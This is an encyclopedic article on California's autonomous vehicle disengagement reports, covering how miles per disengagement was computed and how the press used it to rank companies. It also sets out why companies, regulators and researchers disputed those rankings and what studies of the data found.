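# California's autonomous vehicle disengagement reports and the dispute over miles per disengagement

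## What companies had to report and how the press made a ranking of it

Companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to file annual disengagement reports. The reports gave the distance the cars had driven themselves and listed each time they had to stop doing so because the technology failed or safety required it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the testing, introduced the requirement in 2014 and abolished it in April 2026. It published the first reports in January 2016 and the last in February 2026. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements and ranked companies by the result. Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and Cruise (then owned by General Motors) called the practice misleading.

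### Three permits

Testing usually starts with a person at the wheel. The system steers, brakes and accelerates while this test driver watches the road and takes over if the system hands back control or seems about to make a mistake. Under section 227.32 of the California Code of Regulations, the test driver must work for the manufacturer or on its behalf, know the limits of the technology and be able to drive the vehicle safely in all the conditions of the test. In driverless testing, nobody sits ready to take the wheel, but a communication link lets a remote operator see where the car is and talk to anyone inside.

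California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which is operation beyond testing. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the legislature authorized testing in 2012, the DMV issued rules for testing with a driver in 2014, and its rules for driverless testing and deployment took effect on April 2, 2018. Under section 228.02 of the California Code of Regulations, deployment includes carrying passengers or goods for a fee and making the vehicle available to the public. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that in January 2025, 31 companies could test with a driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy. A company can hold several permits at once, and whether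 a mile appeared in the reports depended on the permit under which the car drove it.

### What counted as a disengagement

Test cars switch in and out of autonomous mode all day, mostly for dull reasons, and the DMV did not want a record of every switch. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, limited the term to three situations:

- The autonomous mode went off because a failure of the technology had come to light.
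- Safe operation required the test driver to switch it off and "take immediate manual control of the vehicle".
- In a driverless vehicle, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone or something to deactivate the technology.

The original rule had only the first two clauses. The DMV added the driverless clause when it rewrote the section in 2018. Because the second clause says "required", a test driver who takes over to smooth the ride, or out of mild unease, has not necessarily had a disengagement in the legal sense. The company decided which takeovers met the test. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) quotes the DMV's explanation at the time, which was that it wanted to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". In 2026 the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including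 precautionary ones, which does not match the rule's text.

### What went into a report

Companies filled in a standard California DMV form, the later version of which is titled *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). Each disengagement got one row, with the date, the vehicle's identification number, whether the vehicle could operate without a driver and whether one was present. The row also recorded whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement, the type of road and a free-text description of the cause. The DMV wanted the description written in language that a non-technical reader could follow. A second part of the form listed each vehicle's autonomous miles by month and its disengagements for the year. The form had no column for how serious a disengagement was or how difficult the driving had been.

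The reporting fields changed in substance only once, in the 2018 rewrite of the 2014 rule. The rewrite dropped the requirements to report whether a disengagement was part of a planned test and how many seconds passed between the car's alert and the driver taking control. The 2020 form already had a column for who initiated the disengagement, although The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) describes that information as new in the 2023 data.

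A reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and the report was due on January 1. A company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to November 30 of the following year, so a newcomer could test for almost two years before the public saw any numbers. Uber, which got its permit in the spring of 2017, did not have to file a report until January 2019.

### One line, followed to the published rate

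One line in Waymo's 2016 report, for March 2016, lists the road type as "Street", the category as "Failure Detection", the time to takeover as 1.7 seconds and the cause as a software discrepancy.

The car was probably in or near Mountain View, where Waymo did most of its California driving that year. Waymo's cars checked themselves continuously and handed over control when they found, for example, a broken connection between the main and backup driving systems or an implausible GPS reading. In this case, the software detected a fault and alerted the test driver with a sound and a light. The driver took control 1.7 seconds later, compared with an average of 0.90 seconds that year. The line gives no further detail about the fault.

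When the test driver took over before the car asked for it, Waymo's engineers replayed the event in a simulator to estimate what the car and everyone around it would have done without the intervention. They used the result to judge whether the event mattered for safety. Waymo said its cars switched out of autonomous mode "many thousands" of times a year, of which it reported 124.

The March line was one of seven that month, over 27,453 autonomous miles, and one of 51 in the year that Waymo put down to software. The year's total was 635,868 miles. The calculation that made the headlines is then:

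miles per disengagement = autonomous test miles ÷ reported disengagements

In 2016, Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 miles, or 5,128 miles per disengagement. Waymo itself published the inverse, 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Both figures give a software fault the same weight as a takeover for bad weather, of which Waymo reported one.

### What the reports left out

Companies had to report only their testing on California's public roads, not driving on private roads and test tracks, driving in other states, or simulation. The exclusions covered much of some companies' testing. In 2017 Waymo drove 352,545 of its nearly two million autonomous miles in California, as The Robot Report noted at the time, because it had moved much of its testing to Phoenix. Aurora, another developer, drove only 13,429 autonomous miles in the state in 2019 while running more than 750,000 simulated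 tests a day.

Systems below Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, were also exempt, because California does not treat them as autonomous. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in limited conditions, and a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" counted as Level 2, so its customers' miles never entered the data. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that the company had logged no autonomous test miles in the state for six straight years.

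Companies did not have to report miles driven under a deployment permit, and this exemption came to matter most. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. All companies together reported roughly 22.6 million test miles for the three reporting years from December 2022 to November 2025. Even if Waymo had driven every one of those test miles, the disengagement reports would have left out most of the driving by the state's largest operator.

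### The rates

The table gives miles per disengagement for Waymo (Google's self-driving project until December 2016) and for one other leading company. In the first two periods, Google drove more than 90% of all the miles, so no other company provides a useful comparison.

| Year to November 30 | Test miles, all companies | Waymo | Another leading company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | about 451,000 | 1,244 | – |
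| 2016 | under 670,000 | 5,128 | – |
| 2017 | about 500,000 | 5,596 | Cruise: 1,254 |
| 2018 | over 2 million | 11,017 | Cruise: about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 2.88 million | 13,219 | Cruise: 12,221 |
| 2023 | 9.07 million | 17,311 | Zoox: 177,602 |
| 2025 | over 9 million | 19,234 | Zoox: 60,682 |

The first three Waymo rates are calculated from the counts it filed, and Waymo (2019) published the fourth. The 2019 rates come from Claims Journal, an insurance trade site, which took them from the DMV's data in February 2020. It also reported that Cruise's rate had risen 134 percent in a year, which puts the 2018 figure near 5,200. For 2017, The Robot Report gave Cruise 127,516 miles, but Cruise's filing has 131,676, according to *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, a press article that Consumer Watchdog reposted. Dividing the filed mileage by 105 disengagements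 gives 1,254 miles per disengagement.

The later rates appear to count only test miles driven with a human driver aboard. Waymo's 2023 rate of 17,311 miles per disengagement can be reproduced only by dividing its 3.67 million miles with a driver by 212 disengagements, leaving out another 1.19 million driverless test miles. Zoox's rate is likewise based on 710,409 miles with a driver and four disengagements. A fifth disengagement would have cut it to about 142,000. Cruise drove 583,624 miles with a driver that year but has no rate because it reported no disengagements. The 2025 rates, from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, also appear to exclude driverless miles, since the three companies it lists total 4.7 million miles and the state total included 4.2 million driverless miles.

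Total mileage fell to nearly 2 million in 2020, then rose to 4.1 million in 2021 and 5.7 million in 2022. Juliussen's *Looking at Nine-Year Trends of California Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024) dates the first driverless test miles to 2021, when there were only 25,000. Total mileage halved to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* gives Waymo's shift from testing to deployment as the likely reason. The loss of Cruise's mileage must also explain much of the drop, since Cruise had driven 2.6 million of the 2023 test miles before the DMV suspended its permits that October.

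### From rate to ranking

The press drew conclusions about quality from the first reports. Fortune (2016) thought Google's filing gave a clearer picture of "how dependable Google's software is" than its accident record did. A year later, TechRadar's *The most reliable self-driving cars belong to Alphabet's Waymo* compared Waymo's 5,128 miles per disengagement with Uber's one and called Uber's record 5,128 times worse. TechRadar added that Uber's number came from a different source, not a DMV report.

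The press ranked companies most plainly when it covered the 2017 data, published early in 2018. The Drive's headline was "Waymo Self-Driving Cars Are the Most Competent, CA Reports Say". The Robot Report said Waymo was "leading the pack", called its cars "hands down the most reliable on Calif. roads", and described every company behind Cruise as "playing in the minor leagues". Claims Journal (2018) also led with Waymo needing less human backup than its rivals, though it called the reports a "rare and incomplete snapshot". The habit lasted, and Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* described the reports covering 2021 as "essentially a sign of how safe these machines are".

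Takeovers per mile are weak evidence of safety, and some reporters refused to treat them as a measure of it. Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, calculated that Bosch had 1,467 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016 and Waymo had 0.2, but warned that this did not mean Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer, because each company counted disengagements differently. By 2024 The Robot Report had reached a similar view. It told readers that disengagement reports were a poor guide to how companies compared, though it still listed the top three by miles per disengagement.

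Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, used the same figures mainly to question whether any of the cars could do without a driver, rather than to rank the companies. In the group's *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, its privacy director, John Simpson, asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel when the technology had handed control to the driver 272 times and drivers had stepped in another 69 times. Those are the 341 disengagements in the first row of the table, presented as a total instead of a rate. The total is fair evidence that the cars of 2015 still needed test drivers, but it cannot show how often a takeover prevented a crash.

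Consumer Watchdog repeated the argument when new data came out, not always carefully. *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle "Disengagement Reports" Show Robot Cars Not Safe* (2018) misprinted Waymo's 5,596 miles per disengagement as 5,506 and called the result slightly worse than the previous year's 5,127, though either figure was an improvement. In 2026 the group began ranking companies too, saying that Nuro, Uber's robotaxi partner, had failed to meet the standard set by Waymo and Zoox. Nuro's rate had fallen from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. When it released those figures in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California DMV had repeated that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

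### Was there anything else to go on?

Reporters often justified the ranking by the lack of alternatives. Claims Journal wrote in 2020 that the data were the only standardized measure of the technology open to the American public. That was slightly too strong even then, because California also had collision reports. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies with a testing permit to report, within ten days, any crash that caused damage, injury or death. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) assembled 259 of these reports, up to March 2020, in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*.

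Crash reports alone do not give a crash rate. That also requires the miles driven, which came from the disengagement reports. The Robot Report needed both to calculate its figure of one Cruise crash per 5,985 miles in 2017. Other states provided less data. Arizona and Pennsylvania, where Uber was testing in early 2017, did not require companies to report disengagements. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *2023 Autonomous Vehicle Self-Certification Testing Report* (2023) lists collisions and moving violations for three companies, and every entry is zero. I think California's disengagement reports were the main public record in the United States of the distance driven and the failures that test drivers caught in time, and the crash data could not replace them.

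Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports nationwide, including from deployed vehicles. Companies reported 927 crashes in the twelve months before June 2026. Crash reports are much better evidence about harm than a count of takeovers. But Safe Self Drive's *The AV Monthly Supercut* (2026) points out that NHTSA does not adjust the numbers for distance driven, so a company can look worse than another simply because its vehicles drive more.

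The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, fills part of the gap left by the deployment exemption. Its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets out the operating data that robotaxi companies must file every three months. These filings describe passenger service, not the performance of the driving system under test, and they can be incomplete. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, a tracker built on the filings, companies may redact trip fields or entire tables of numbers while the commission reviews their confidentiality claims.

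## Why companies and outside experts said the ranking misled

Early in 2020, three developers told the public to stop judging them by miles per disengagement. The first was Kyle Vogt, co-founder and chief technology officer of Cruise. In a January essay quoted by Claims Journal, he called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and dismissed as a myth the idea that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Urmson (2020) made a similar case in *Defining Progress in 2020* on behalf of Aurora, which he ran after leading Google's car project. On February 26, the day the DMV released the 2019 data, Waymo tweeted that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into its system and did not distinguish the company from its rivals, as Reuters reported in *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports* (2020).

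The California DMV (2020), which collected the numbers, wrote that the reports were "not intended to compare one company with another". Its spokesman explained that permit holders had different goals and tested in different places and conditions. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in self-driving cars, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in a press interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*.

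Some of the objections rest on arithmetic, and others on guesses about how people behave under pressure.

### Companies decided which takeovers to count

Brad Templeton, a commentator who worked on Google's car project until 2013 and owns some Google stock, sorted takeovers into five kinds in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021). The table lists them and shows how the rule applies to each, by his reading.

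| Kind | What happens | Did a company have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Without the takeover, the car would crash, break the law or cause another safety incident | Yes |
| Precautionary | The driver fears danger, but a simulation later shows the car would have coped | Depends on how the company reads "required" |
| Software | The system detects a fault and asks the driver to take over | Yes, but the company sets the threshold for a fault |
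| Traffic | The car hesitates or holds others up, and the driver steps in out of courtesy | No |
| General | The driver takes a break, ends a shift or reaches a road the car cannot handle | No |

Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. The rule already let Cruise leave those takeovers out of its reports, which weakens this complaint.

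Precautionary takeovers are harder to assess. Waymo used simulator replays to exclude those where nothing bad would have happened. Templeton thought this was probably the right approach, because a test driver should never hesitate to take over for the sake of a government report. But the result depends on what counts as bad. Koopman (2020), in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, imagined a company that reports a takeover only if the simulated car hits something. That company would not report a takeover if the simulated car missed a pedestrian by an inch. Waymo's test was broader, since it looked for events with "safety significance", but outsiders could not check what threshold it used.

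Disengagements for software faults also depended on developers' judgment. Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) points out that driving software produces warnings all the time, and developers choose which ones are serious enough to make it give up control. Aurora also had its drivers take over before any situation the system had not yet learned to handle, which once included unprotected left turns. It called these policy disengagements, and a cautious company with an unfinished system will have many of them by design.

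Apple's figures show how much the counting rule can matter. Its published rate went from about 1 mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, an apparent hundredfold improvement, but Apple had changed its rule in July 2018, according to a letter it sent the DMV, reported by AppleInsider. From April 2017 to June 2018, it counted every driver takeover and every handover by the software, for a total of 76,557 in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July, it counted only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It recorded 28 of those in 56,135 miles, or one per 2,005 miles.

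The 2018 figure of about 1 mile per disengagement therefore combines two incompatible counts. Apple reported 69,510 disengagements for that reporting year, all but 28 of them from before the counting method changed. Its miles per disengagement in 2019 were one-seventeenth of the figure for the second half of 2018.

That decline was real if Apple kept the new rule, as it had told the DMV it expected to. But the system initiated 52 of the 64 disengagements in 2019, and the most common cause was a "controls discrepancy", according to AppleInsider's *Apple greatly reduced autonomous vehicle testing in 2019*. That sounds more like the old category of software faults than near misses. Apple may have widened its rule again, or its cars may have got worse. Either way, the rise from 1 to 118 miles per disengagement does not measure progress.

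The companies were partly to blame for the confusion. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in autonomy, told Claims Journal that they were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, although the rules required enough detail to show what had triggered it. The DMV did make eight companies add fuller descriptions to their 2017 reports, according to Consumer Watchdog.

### Easy miles and hard miles

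Urmson asked whether 100 million miles on flat, dry, empty roads were comparable to 100 miles in a city like Pittsburgh. Smith said if he wanted to look good, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere. He also said a company that registered and never tested would look good. That argument is less convincing, because a company with no miles has no rate and can't be ranked.

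An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a system disengages once per 20,000 miles on freeways and once per 2,000 miles in cities, and its owner drives it 100,000 miles in a year:

- With 90% of the miles on freeways, it has 4.5 disengagements there and 5 in the city on average. That makes 9.5 in all, or about 10,500 miles per disengagement.
- With 10% of the miles on freeways, it has 0.5 there and 45 in the city. That makes 45.5, or about 2,200 miles per disengagement.

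The same system drives almost five times as many miles per disengagement when tested mostly on freeways as when tested mostly in the city. A rival that disengages twice as often on both kinds of road would still average about 5,300 miles per disengagement with 90% freeway driving, more than the better system would average when tested mostly in the city.

Harder driving conditions seem to explain why Waymo's miles per disengagement dropped sharply in 2021, when it moved testing into San Francisco. Choi reported that its total mileage more than tripled that year, to over 2.3 million. Waymo narrowly led Cruise in 2019, but Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in suburbs and on freeways, so Cruise's result may have been more impressive.

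Harder roads can also hide a single company's progress. Aurora's rate fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles between its 2018 and 2019 reports. In *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (2020), Urmson wrote that the cars by then encountered about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians in a typical mile.

The DMV could have fixed much of this by adding a column to its form. Companies gave the road type for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. In 2016 Waymo reported 112 disengagements on streets and 12 on highways, but without the mileage on each, nobody could calculate separate rates.

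### Small counts

Waymo's reported disengagements fell from 0.20 per thousand miles in 2016 to 0.18 in 2017. Waymo's *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018) called this "a continued improvement", but the drop may have been due to chance.

Suppose disengagements are random, independent events with a constant underlying rate. The number in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, which varies by roughly the square root of the count. Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of anywhere from 103 to 148. Its 63 in 2017 are compatible with 48 to 81. Dividing the miles by those limits gives a range for each rate:

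| Company and year | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo 2015 | 341 | 1,244 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
| Waymo 2016 | 124 | 5,128 | 4,300 to 6,200 |
| Waymo 2017 | 63 | 5,596 | 4,400 to 7,300 |
| Waymo 2020 | 21 | 29,945 | 19,600 to 48,400 |
| Cruise 2020 | 27 | 28,520 | 19,600 to 43,300 |
| AutoX 2020 | 2 | 20,367 | 5,600 to 168,000 |

If Waymo's true rate had not changed between 2016 and 2017, chance would still produce a gap at least as big as the one reported more than half the time. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021), the source of the 2020 counts, put Waymo first, Cruise second and AutoX, a Chinese developer, "a distant third". The data cannot support that order, because AutoX had only two disengagements, and one more or one fewer would have put its rate at about 13,600 or 40,700 miles per disengagement. Disengagements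 also tend to cluster, because one software bug can cause several before engineers fix it, so the true uncertainty ranges are probably wider.

Waymo's gain between 2015 and 2016 is far too large to be explained by chance, but most of it came from one category. Waymo (2016) reported that failures detected by the system fell 89% per mile, while takeovers that drivers made for safety fell only 19%. The smaller drop could be chance, since the number of safety takeovers rose from 69 to about 80 while miles driven rose 50%.

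Cruise announced that it had had no reportable disengagements in the last three months of 2020 and called this a tenfold improvement on a year earlier. A count of zero cannot support a specific multiple, but it can give a lower limit on miles per disengagement. If a company drives some distance without a disengagement, its true rate is probably better than one per third of that distance, because at any worse rate the chance of having none would be less than 5%. Cruise drove 770,049 miles in 2020. If it drove a quarter of them in those three months, its true rate was probably at least 64,000 miles per disengagement. That would be a real improvement on the year's average of 28,520, provided that Cruise had not changed where it drove or how it counted disengagements.

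### Pressure on the test driver

Koopman worried mainly about safety during the tests themselves. Telling drivers to take over early worsens a company's rate, so a company can improve its rate by letting borderline moments run. He imagined a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver sees no cross traffic, remembers the disengagement count and lets the car go through. Urmson also spoke of an "odd incentive", in which drivers hesitate to take over because they feel pressure to keep the count down.

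Vogt described pressure on companies to choose easy routes. He wrote that to keep disengagements down, they curated demonstrations, avoided cyclists and pedestrians, and limited the maneuvers their cars would attempt. The law firm Fenwick said the metric favored road testing over simulation. That mattered to Aurora, which estimated that one simulated mile could be as informative as 1,000 on the open road.

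There is much less evidence that any of this happened. Koopman wrote that he was not accusing anyone of doing it deliberately, and Urmson was describing what drivers would do if a company judged itself by the rate. Vogt claimed that it was happening, but he named no company or route in the passage Jalopnik quoted. Apple adopted its new counting rule, which looks like a response to the ranking, before the public had seen any of its numbers. The rule also changed what Apple reported rather than when drivers took over. Apple and Waymo both told the DMV that their drivers were free to take over whenever they thought it necessary.

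Waymo's simulations offer some protection, because drivers have no reason to think about the count at the wheel if engineers decide afterwards which disengagements to include. The engineers may then be tempted to keep the count low, which is less dangerous on the road but can distort the data more. The concern that drivers will delay taking over still deserves weight even without a documented case, because waiting too long can cause a crash and the public would be unlikely to find out why.

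### Miles that never entered the rate

By the mid-2020s the deployment exemption had removed most of Waymo's driving from its rate, and the remaining test miles were not representative of its driving as a whole. A company that already has a mature version of its system in service has most reason to keep test drivers for new vehicles, new software and new places. In 2021 Waymo objected that the rate could not predict real-world performance because its testing covered different vehicles, software platforms and environments. This mix of testing may help explain why Zoox's 2023 rate was ten times Waymo's, though a difference in counting rules would explain the gap just as well. Chance does not explain it. Zoox had only four disengagements, but the 95% range for its rate still starts at about 69,000 miles per disengagement, four times Waymo's rate.

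Counting takeovers in deployed cars would not have solved the problem, because those cars have no test driver to take over. Crashes per mile are a better measure for them. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo's research, based on more than 220 million miles without a human driver across the United States, shows 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse compared with human drivers. But Axios notes that companies report their data inconsistently, so there is no common standard for judging their safety claims.

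Cruise's record shows how poorly the rate could reflect events on the road. For the year to November 2022, Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles, or nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement. It reported none for the following year. During that second year, on October 2, 2023, another car struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran her over. The Cruise car stopped, but it misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet, as Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise did not at first tell some regulators about the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, after what Scientific American described as a failure to report the event fully and on time.

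The disengagement rate covered cars with a test driver, but the car in the crash had none. Driverless cars were a large part of Cruise's operation, and the company accounted for 63% of all driverless test miles in the state that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Cars Covered 5x More Test Miles in California in 2023* (2024). The system also caused harm by staying on and making the wrong decision, a kind of failure that disengagement counts don't include.

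A company could therefore report a year without disengagements and still have a dangerous flaw in its cars. The comparison cannot show that Cruise's zero was false, or that its cars were more dangerous than its rivals', because a single crash does not establish a crash rate. The suspension is also weak evidence that Cruise's cars were more dangerous, since it was based partly on what Cruise had told regulators. The kind of measure Cruise preferred gave no warning either. Vogt had promised an "apples-to-apples comparison" of Cruise's cars with human drivers, and in 2023, months before the crash, the company announced after a million driverless miles that its cars were safer on average than human drivers.

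### The critics had advertised their own rates

McPherson thought some of the companies' objections were valid but that others seemed "disingenuous". The companies' earlier publicity gives some support to that criticism. In 2016 Urmson, then at Google, found it encouraging that "the numbers are going down", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015*. Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* (2017) presented the fall from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles as a "four-fold improvement". In February 2019 Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations, but a year later it said the metric offered no relevant insights.

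In those twelve months, Cruise's miles per disengagement rose from less than half of Waymo's to within 8% of it. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a motive. Waymo had told the DMV in 2016 that it was not trying to minimize disengagements, and its 2019 post also called for a wider range of data. It had mostly promoted its own trend rather than its place in a ranking. However, its 2020 statement was broader and is hard to reconcile with what it had written about that trend.

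Cruise moved in the opposite direction, from criticizing the metric to promoting its own result. In February 2021, a year after Vogt's essay, its head of government affairs, Robert Grant, wrote that the company was proud of its improved figure of 28,520 miles per disengagement. GovTech's *Cruise Sets 2020 Mileage Record for AV Testing in California* includes his statement just below Vogt's remark about the myth.

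The companies had an interest in discrediting the metric, but people without a fleet to promote made the same criticisms. Defenders could fairly say that the data were public and that companies had to report them even in a bad year. The DMV revoked two permits in February 2020 because their holders had not filed reports, and a year later it suspended the permit of a company that had tested on public roads without submitting one. Piekniewski (2020), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, considered the numbers "essentially flawed" but plotted them anyway because they were the only official ones.

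Comparing a company's results from year to year also avoids some of the problems of a ranking. The trend can be informative if the counting rule and the mix of roads stay about the same and the counts are large enough. Waymo's improvement from 2015 to 2016 plausibly meets those conditions, but Apple's from 2018 to 2019 does not.

The critics disagreed about the remedy. Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, wanted clearer rules on when a test driver should take over and fuller descriptions of what the car had been doing. Koopman wanted California to stop requiring disengagement reports and instead encourage companies to report measures of how safely they were testing.

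## What researchers learned from the data

Researchers began analyzing the reports soon after the DMV published the first ones. Most set aside the ranking and studied narrower questions, such as how quickly test drivers took over and what had caused the disengagements. They paid less attention to whether companies with more disengagements also had more crashes, as readers of the ranking assumed.

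### How quickly drivers took over

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) used the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact takeover times. Drivers took over in an average of 0.83 seconds in 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds in 487 at Mercedes-Benz.

The test drivers were trained and expected trouble, and their reaction times were measured only from the moment the car alerted them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner would react, or how quickly a driver would react without an alert. Dixit and colleagues expected owners to react more slowly.

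The researchers also found that drivers' reaction times lengthened as a company's total mileage grew, and they attributed this to drivers trusting the system more. Nobody measured trust, however, and the correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. The DMV stopped collecting reaction times in 2018, so researchers could not follow the trend in later reports.

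A second finding has the same weakness. In months when the system handed back control more often per mile, drivers also took over more often on their own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. Dixit and colleagues again attributed this to trust, but a bad software release or a harder route would raise both rates. The data also came from two companies whose overall rates differed almost a thousandfold, and a gap that large can produce a correlation by itself.

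### Who ended autonomous mode, and why

In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018) used data from 2014 to 2017 to examine triggers, trends and the average distance driven before a failure. They called the companies' data fragmented. According to Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, they also said the rule's wording and structure made the reports less clear and useful.

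Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) had far more records for *Exploring the Who, What, When, Where, and Why of Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, but could use less than 4% of them. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018. According to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Boggs and colleagues excluded about 147,000 from two companies that had described every driver takeover as "operator takeover". They excluded thousands more for other reasons, such as when it was unclear who or what had initiated the disengagement or when it was part of a planned test. That left 5,731.

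Test drivers initiated 75% of those disengagements. Planning errors caused 35%, hardware and software faults 26%, perception errors 21%, the environment or other road users 12%, and control errors 7%. These shares describe only the companies that wrote informative reports, and those companies may not be typical.

Boggs and colleagues also found that the driver was more likely to have initiated a disengagement if it happened on a street than if it happened on a freeway. This finding concerns who ended autonomous mode. Without mileage by road type, nobody could tell how often disengagements occurred on each. Ward took the finding to suggest that city streets gave the systems fewer unforeseen problems than freeways did, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

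### Turning descriptions into categories

Researchers must sort thousands of free-text descriptions to count the causes of disengagements. They usually base their categories on the stages of the driving software. Perception detects what is around the car, localization works out where the car is, prediction estimates what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control carries it out.

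*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) shows word by word how coders labeled the description "driver disengagement due to planning discrepancy in the determination of autonomous vehicle speed". They marked "driver disengagement" as the effect and "planning discrepancy" as the cause, and put the cause in the planning category. They left the other words unlabeled, so the count doesn't show that the problem concerned speed.

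Three student workers labeled descriptions this way. Zhang and colleagues then trained ELECTRA, a language model, first on general sentences about causes and effects and then on the disengagement reports. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, was 0.90 out of 1. The best score was 0.75 when a model had to identify the cause and categorize it in a single step.

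Without preset categories, Ward used an algorithm to group the 312 distinct descriptions in the 2023 reports by topic, based on their wording, and then named the eight groups by hand. Khan and colleagues coded the 2022 and 2023 reports by hand and tested whether language models could reproduce the 2023 coding from 2022 examples. Google's Gemini Pro matched the human coders on 95% of all reports but on only 78% of the distinct descriptions. The 95% figure overstates the model's accuracy because companies repeated the same sentences across their reports, so one correct answer could count hundreds of times.

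Pasted descriptions also distort the findings. Ward attributed 1,926 of the 2023 disengagements to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan, and concluded that fully autonomous cars still had a long way to go. Khan and colleagues classified 60% of Apple's 3,194 reports for that year, or about 1,916, under prediction. Nearly all of Ward's largest category therefore probably came from a few stock phrases in Apple's reports.

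Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, analyzed 39,273 disengagements, mostly from 2019 to 2022. The table lists their results alongside those of the other studies.

| Study | Years | Disengagements | Apple's share | Initiated by driver | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | excluded | 75% | Planning, 35% |
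| Zhang and colleagues | 2014–2020 | 9,511 | excluded | 82% | Control, 25% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2019–2022 | 39,273 | 20% | 77% | Operator takeover, 39% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022 | 8,216 | 73% | 89% | Planning, 29% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2023 | 6,562 | 49% | 84% | Prediction, 31% |

The row for Zhang and colleagues counts only reports with both a coded cause and a known initiator. In all five rows, drivers initiated most disengagements, but the causes vary so much that differences in which companies were covered and how causes were coded must explain much of the variation. "Operator takeover", the largest category for Kohanpour and colleagues, identifies who acted but not the cause. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz supplied 61% of the records in that study. Its mileage by company is unreliable, since it lists 11,234 miles for Cruise, which drove 770,049 in 2020 alone, but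 the cause counts do not depend on the mileage column.

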